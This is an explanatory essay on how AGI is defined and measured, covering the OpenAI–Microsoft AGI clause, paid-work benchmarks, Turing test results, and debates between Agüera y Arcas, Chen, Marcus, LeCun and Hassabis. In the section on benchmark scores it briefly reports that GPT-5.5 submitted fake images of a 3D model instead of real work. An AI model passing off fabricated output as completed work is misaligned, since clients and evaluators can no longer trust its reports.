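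Fortune reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, but its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI named no panel members and gave no criteria in the announcement. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they again did not state the definition.

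Two months later the two companies switched to fixed terms. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft published the same terms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of OpenAI's principles also emphasizes AGI less than the Charter did.

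The two companies had good reason to make the definition precise. They reportedly tried a profit figure, then appointed a panel, and finally settled on dates. This suggests that the Charter's wording is too loose to decide who gets paid, but the evidence is weak because the companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI, for example, gained the right to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

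### What tests of paid work show

Researchers have begun to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of the main tests and finds very different scores.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Work covered | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
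| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the work against a list of requirements | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval comes closest to the Charter's definition. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro means that graders preferred the model's work on 60% of tasks and called it a tie on another 14%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a much newer model, doesn't list a GDPval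 score. Its tests of professional work include AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do on Upwork, at an average of about $600 each. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work across 23 fields. One project required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three people judge whether each AI submission is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports that the judges agree 94.4% of the time.

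Scores on the index have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard in October 2025. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the new models as automating substantially more freelance work than earlier ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

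The July comparison was not quite equal. According to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Fable 5 had a budget limit of $150 per project, while the other models had a limit of $50. American export controls also interrupted its evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6% and still come first.

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap comes from the type of work. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which language models are good at, while many projects in the Remote Labor Index require animations, audio or engineering drawings. Software also matters. One of the index's set-ups ran on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work, so the models had to use less capable substitutes. Brand and Burnham suspect that better tools would have raised the scores on both the index and APEX-Agents. The July agents had better tools,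 including a second AI that criticised each submission from the client's point of view and sent it back for corrections.

The way tasks are designed also affects scores. GDPval uses tasks written for the test and supplies only the information needed. APEX-Agents uses tasks designed to be hard for AI models and mixes the relevant files with others from unrelated projects. On APEX-Agents, a model that can value a company might still lose marks by opening the wrong spreadsheet.

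A project with several parts is also easier to fail. If an agent has a 90% chance of making each of the six earbud files acceptably, and its failures are independent, all six will be acceptable only about 53% of the time. But a project's length alone is a poor explanation for failure. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, while ifeng reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

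Changing the judge can affect a score more than changing the model. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges on the index, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge, but Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable in this case because the judge checks for specific facts.

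None of these tests covers most paid work. They leave out physical jobs, which were a large part of Nilsson's list, and they give the AI one set of instructions with no chance to ask the client what she meant. Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could replace whole professions. They think an AI that scored so well would mostly change how people work, by leading them to delegate and check more. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls what is missing "messiness", such as ambiguous instructions and situations where the outcome matters more than the steps. A score of 74% on GDPval is therefore impressive for office tasks, but it doesn't mean that an AI could hold 74% of office jobs.

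### Objections to the economic definition

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product can make a great deal of money. The iPhone has earned billions and is not generally intelligent. This is a decisive objection to using profit as the test, but it doesn't defeat the Charter's definition, because an iPhone can't outperform people at most work. Profit can also understate ability, since a company whose AI could do every job might earn very little if competitors gave away equally good models.

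A harder problem is that the set of paid tasks changes as machines take them over. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of projects posted on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In early 2026, contracts for generative AI and creative production were up 90% on a year earlier, but the average pay per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also found that demand was shifting and clients wanted new combinations of skills. If clients stop paying people for whatever AI does well, the remaining paid work will always be mostly things AI does badly, so AI might never outperform humans at most paid work.

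One reply is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date, which also fits Nilsson's rule that only the capability matters. But how hard the test is depends on the date, and an early one can make it too easy. In 1800, most paid work in many countries was farm work, and self-driving tractors and harvesters could do much of it without being able to do anything else. Jobs in 2026 are far more varied, so being able to do most of them would be much better evidence of breadth.

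Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often transforms a process instead of copying what people did. Nilsson's list includes dishwashers, but a dishwashing machine doesn't wash plates the way a person does, and a strict comparison with human dishwashers would miss why it is useful. Economic definitions can accommodate this if they judge only the result, in this case clean plates.

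Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence also applies here. A company could train a system separately for every existing occupation, and the system might still be unable to learn a new one. It would be an AGI under the Charter's definition on the day of the test, but its owners would discover the weakness as jobs changed. An economic test repeated every few years would therefore be harder to pass by preparation alone.

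Finally, the definition leaves out abilities that people use mainly without pay. A father's unpaid care for his own children may not count as economically valuable work, though the definition still covers skills such as cooking and telling bedtime stories, because nannies are paid to use them. But parents rarely hire anyone to decide how strict to be with a teenager over many years. Someone who wants to predict unemployment can reasonably ignore this gap, but it is harder to ignore in a definition of intelligence, because raising a child well takes as much judgement as many paid jobs.

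## The view that today's AI is already generally intelligent

Some researchers think AGI already exists, and that people who deny it are confusing "general" with "complete". They argue that a system can be generally intelligent if it handles a wide range of tasks reasonably well, even if it is bad at some of them, just as a person can have a general education without having read every book.

### Broad but weak

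In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the models behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although those models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models to the 1945 computer ENIAC. It was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but people still call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do many different things.

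The argument depends on separating breadth from performance. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which the models of 2023 were broad. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of task, worked with images and sometimes sound as well as text, and used dozens of languages. They could also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the user's message, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, a user could define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. "Give" and "take" would be a correct answer.

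Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument mainly on in-context learning, which lets a language model attempt tasks its designers never thought of. They consider a system narrow if it does only the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if there are fifty of them. They conclude that language models can competently do "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as people can pose and answer the task in ordinary language and measure the result. These conditions exclude buttoning a coat, and perhaps deciding how strict to be with a teenager, since there is no agreed way to score the decision.

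Agüera y Arcas has since put more weight on language itself. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Developers train a language model on a seemingly narrow task, predicting the next word in a text, but doing this well takes knowledge of the world. A model is more likely to complete "she left the ice cream in the hot car, and when she came back it had" correctly if it has picked up something about heat. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that people who lose the ability to speak after a brain injury may still be able to do mathematics or compose music, but he says language and other abilities aren't cleanly separate in language models. Models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

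This is a good argument that people can ask a language model to do an unlimited range of things, but it doesn't show that the model will do them well. You can also ask a six-year-old to explain a rental contract, but you are unlikely to get a good explanation. To count as general, a system presumably has to do the tasks to some minimum standard, so generality can't be entirely separate from performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a single yes or no, but their word "competently" still implies a minimum standard, which they don't specify.

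In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed their essay in a long line of premature announcements. He noted that in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. Past false alarms are a reason to check a new claim carefully, but they don't refute it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also believes that robust AI needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that if such a critic means a system without this machinery won't work, a good result on a well-made test proves him wrong. If he means the system wouldn't count as intelligent however well it did, they think he should explain what the test missed and improve the test.

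### The argument from clear cases

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to data science, published a similar argument in *Nature* in 2026. They set a stricter standard for general intelligence than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, or strong performance within those areas.

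They then say that a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, being able to do every cognitive task, thinking the way people do, or surpassing people. No person is perfect or can do everything, so requiring either would hold machines to a higher standard than people. Chen sums up their conclusion about large language models (LLMs) as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

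They don't offer an exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they rely on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is better at arithmetic. They also rely on the kind of evidence we accept for intelligence in one another. We judge whether a new colleague is intelligent by talking to her and seeing how she deals with problems, not by examining her brain, and no single conversation settles it.

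Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't require the third level, because hardly anyone makes revolutionary discoveries.

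It is sensible to start with clear cases, such as a person and a calculator, but they help less with a system that resembles both. A chatbot can discuss a wide range of subjects, as a person can, but it usually waits for someone to give it a task, as a calculator does. The clear cases don't settle which resemblance matters more.

The philosophers who commented at Daily Nous mostly focused on what Chen and colleagues leave out. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't do this independently, but say an oracle that only answered questions, always accurately, would still be intelligent. Conner thinks they overlook the difference between intelligence and *general* intelligence, because an oracle might have only the first.

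They also argue that general intelligence doesn't need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. He had also moved around normally until his early twenties, so his case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that someone can acquire it without ever having moved.

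Daniel Story points out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They start from a common definition of AGI, which requires a system to do nearly every cognitive task that people can. But when critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to require them, even though their own definition already uses humans as the standard. They could reply that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but their argument would then depend heavily on what counts as "cognitive".

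Critics also say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer this objection less convincingly. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level is as good at chess as one who took one year. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. The example works only if intelligence is the same as skill, which he denies.

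### A machine that passed the Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and has to decide which is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, Chen's co-author.)

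Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some of the language models got only some background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators weren't guessing. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human in the 1,023 games.

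| AI system | All games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Both models passed when they had the persona. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more than 50% of the time. They chose ELIZA significantly less than 50% of the time, so they could tell people from a weak machine.

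A perfect imitation of a person should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, which suggests that it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than many people did. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is rather than directly testing intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona instructions told the model to keep most replies under five words and not to pretend to know a lot about the world. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 therefore passed partly by hiding its knowledge, whereas Chen and colleagues' case relies heavily on the expert-level knowledge of language models. The result is good evidence for their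 first level, which requires only adequate conversation, but adds little to the case for the second.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, thinks no amount of good conversation could prove that a machine is intelligent. His example is an enormous look-up table, like Ned Block's, that would pass any typed test. Maudlin says only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

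He also rejects the comparison with how we judge other people. A glance is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but if you learned that a nearby factory made convincing fakes, you would reasonably look more closely. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like our own and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so he considers it sensible, not biased, to ask for more evidence from the models.

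Maudlin is right that the table is a counterexample to any definition based only on behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about actual language models. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real model can work that way. When a real model solves a new problem, it must be doing something other than looking up the answer. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being so large, but this assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

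The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the definition is circular and can't distinguish intelligence from imitation. It could be circular if a "cognitive" task means one that takes intelligence, since defining general intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks would then explain very little. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A list wouldn't answer the objection about imitation, since a system might complete every task on it by imitation. But the more varied and unfamiliar the tasks are, the harder it is to say what the system would be copying.

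In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to the comparison with people for a different reason. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. Engineers built language models to predict text, however, and he thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. He thinks establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

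This standard seems too strict. People wouldn't stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained how the brain produces behaviour. Vannacci could exempt people as the original example of intelligence, but any machine that engineers fully understood would still fail, however capable it was. Text prediction is also only a partial explanation. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the trained model solves a geometry problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

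### Benchmarks and flexible competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that language models score well on benchmarks but deny that the scores show general intelligence. A benchmark tests a particular skill under controlled conditions. Developers can train on similar questions, and the resulting model may do much worse when conditions change slightly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made much the same point in 2023, when they said that a model that passes the bar exam isn't qualified to be a lawyer.

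Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened that meaning. The history is more mixed. Legg and Hutter's definition does cover many environments, but Gubrud's, the earliest known, was about replacing human minds in industry and war, and Goertzel has long treated generality as a matter of degree.

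They give an example of how similar results can come from different processes. In a 2025 study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. The difference matters because a lawyer who doesn't know when she is guessing is dangerous even if she is usually right. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' reply that people misremember things too. But the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, which supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view that the remedy for a bad test is a better test.

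Later results in 2026 have weakened some of the empirical criticisms. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open mathematics problems because the problems were sometimes merely obscure and the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. But the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI has since solved, is one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The criticism that models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations is also weaker now that several have done very well at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, though these are small games with fixed rules.

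They also said that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, citing studies from 2023. That is out of date for office tasks like those in GDPval, but still fair for longer projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, most of which the best agent failed in July. They added that few companies report large financial returns from AI, but this is weak evidence about intelligence, because a company can fail to profit from a brilliant employee.

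Other criticisms still stand, including that models depend heavily on people to choose their tasks and check their work. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. Astra, which OpenAI had just released to some business customers, is better at operating a computer, but it still scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill.

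### Goertzel's doubt about creativity

Goertzel told Musser that Astra lets him get more done but doesn't do anything he couldn't do himself. He said it is faster but lacks a creative spark.

Chen and colleagues can reply that most people don't have much of a creative spark either, if that means originating important new ideas. Goertzel's comparison helps their case in one respect. He is an experienced AI researcher, so a system that could do whatever he can do, only faster, would be well above the level of a typical adult. But he didn't claim that much, because he was describing the work he gives AI, which may not include the work that needs the most originality.

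The Navier–Stokes proof is the obvious evidence against Goertzel, but a different OpenAI model produced it, and Astra only checked it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the work of several. But OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve other long-standing problems in mathematics. Goertzel's doubt is therefore hard to defend for AI in general, at least in mathematics, but he may still be right about Astra's work in other subjects.

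### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026. Asked about AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left others to decide whether Astra met their own definitions. He said AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected, and he thought Astra's ability to operate a computer could mark the start of the "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026).

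Brockman was less definite about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". His interviewer suggested that a true AGI might have to keep learning instead of relying on written notes. Brockman considers that a technical detail. He cares about whether the whole system can learn from its user and adapt, however it stores what it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they treat aids like these notes as covering up missing memory.

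Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. By Roytburg's count, he had declared AGI twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that test in September, and nobody has shown that Astra could pass it. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. An incentive wouldn't make the claim false, but it would be a good reason to want a definition that Huang can't change afterwards.

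The AGI Society, which runs conferences and a journal on the subject, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. For the imitation game it could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the others. Astra's scores also varied widely, from 97.6% on the mathematics test to 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The society noted that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so these scores can't establish whether Astra qualifies.

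One proposed test comes from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who listed ten tasks and said that a system that could do eight would provide strong evidence of generality. According to Roytburg, the tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Halperin says that Astra clearly falls short of this standard. Most well-educated adults would also fail the screenplay task, and Chen and colleagues complain about this kind of double standard. The other two tasks mentioned here are fairer, because ordinary people do them all the time.

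In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh confidently predicted that people would find simple things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. He is probably right, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept this and still call Astra general, because they never said that a general system had to do everything a child can.

They would have more trouble agreeing with Brockman and Huang about the date. If a system only has to be broad to count as AGI, then AGI had arrived by 2023 and Astra is just a much better example of it. For Astra to be the first AGI, it must have passed a level of performance that GPT-5.6 hadn't reached, and neither Brockman nor Huang has said what that level is.

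## The view that no intelligence is general, including ours

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, denies that humans have general intelligence. People who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is years away mostly agree that we do. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues make the same case and argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality altogether.

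### Why people might only seem general

People usually give one of two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can learn to do almost anything with training, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it. By the same reasoning, a bat could conclude that bats are general because they can fly, echolocate and catch moths. Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

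Their main evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for computers, while tasks that people find hard, like chess, have turned out to be much easier for them. The usual explanation is that vision and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while there was no selection for skill at chess. Walking feels simple to us because our ancestors depended on it, even though it is a hard task. LeCun said on the podcast that robots still can't do what any cat can.

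The paradox is good evidence that our abilities are uneven and that we judge difficulty badly. It is weaker evidence that our abilities are narrow, since the same person can both cross a room and play chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues also ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess". They answer that he isn't, because although he is much better than other people, the best computers are far better than he is, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. LeCun says people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough of the branching tree of possible moves in memory as they explore it.

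They describe this as an objective judgement, but it only changes the comparison group from other people to computers. It also concerns performance rather than breadth. A chess program would beat Carlsen every time, but he could learn a new card game from a friend's explanation and the program could not. Showing that human intelligence is narrow requires kinds of task that people can't learn to do well. Their other example, echolocation, is better. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, but none could catch a moth that way. Chollet's example of fitting shapes together in four dimensions supports the same point.

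### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The exact theorem is that all algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain type, if each problem counts equally.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a simple example. Each morning you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only what happened on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two prediction methods. Both predict T on the first day, after which one predicts that each day will be like the day before and the other predicts the opposite.

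| What happens | Errors if you expect the same as yesterday | Errors if you expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Both methods make 12 errors in 24 predictions, which is no better than tossing a coin. Each has one history with no errors, three with one error, three with two, and one with three. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, including those that ignore the past.

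The tie depends on counting all eight histories equally. Suppose a sack of oats lasts three days and is either all good or all bad, with equal probability. Then only TTT and NNN can happen. Expecting the same as yesterday now averages 0.5 errors, and expecting the opposite averages 2.5.

Counting every history equally assumes that the past contains no information about the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that on this assumption the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorem would then make general intelligence futile, which contradicts our experience of a highly structured world.

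Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 1997 version of the theorem that applies to search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape by checking one spot at a time. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when the landscapes in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the spots in any of the landscapes always gives a landscape that is also in the set. With four spots that are each either high or low, there are 16 possible landscapes and 65,535 ways to choose a set of them, but only 31 of those sets meet this condition.

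Real landscapes rarely meet this condition either, because neighbouring spots tend to have similar heights and shuffling would put peaks next to pits. Some search methods can therefore do better than others on real problems. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer", because the advantage isn't guaranteed to be large. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can beat chance when simpler problems are more likely, but they call the result extremely weak.

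Experiments suggest that the advantage is larger in practice. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave neural networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks, laid out as pictures. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables looked nothing like photographs. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple patterns, which they also found in language models before any training. They argue that one flexible learner with this bias can solve a wide range of problems, because real data mostly have simple patterns too.

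David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, agrees that they don't imply all problems are equally likely. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he adds that showing real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the distribution also has to suit the algorithm. In a kitchen where good and bad days alternated, expecting the opposite of yesterday would be the better method.

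Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't need equal weighting. Any method that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. So no learner is best in every conceivable world, which rules out generality in the most extreme sense. But a single learner could still do well at nearly every task that people or machines actually meet.

### Whether specialists always win

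Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is based on limited resources. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. Their slogan is that we shouldn't use the same AI to fold our proteins and our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that one problem.

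This argument is reasonable for proteins and laundry, but it assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. A student who learns algebra once can use it in both physics and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but warn that unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at all of them.

They also allow that one system might match the specialist at proteins and still do the laundry, if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large models already work roughly like this. But such a system would be more general than either specialist in the sense that matters to most people who want AGI, because they care how many kinds of task it can handle, not how it is organised inside.

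### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded publicly to the podcast, saying that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general" in a weaker sense, for a system whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

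The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. On the chess example, he grants that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but he finds it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not universally intelligent and cannot learn everything that is computable. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if brains were, because people have limited time, memory and attention. Within those limits, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

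A simple calculation supports this view. Imagine a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. There are about 10³⁰ sets of answers, and most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one would be to memorise all 10³⁰ results. No person or computer could do this, but nobody would have a reason to want one of these rules. Every finite system is therefore unable to solve an enormous number of possible problems, but most of those problems have nothing in them to understand.

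Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, including an excellent learning program that nobody had yet written, but few people would call it generally intelligent. The difference between a person and the old computer is how much the person can learn in the time she has. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure something very similar.

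Much of what the two sides say is therefore compatible. Both can accept that no finite system is good at every computable task, and that people can learn an impressive range of skills. Goldfeder and colleagues credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize". But unlike Hassabis, they think we can do so only within the range of tasks we evolved to address.

The evidence favours Hassabis on this point. Our ancestors did not survive by doing calculus or designing jet engines. If those count as tasks we evolved to address, the range is so wide that it is odd to call it specialised. If they don't, people have adapted to tasks well outside the range they evolved for. LeCun could reply that jet engines took thousands of people, with writing and instruments, and that no single brain could have designed one from scratch. That is true, but individual engineers still learned the thermodynamics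 they needed.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform humans at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their definition is close to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

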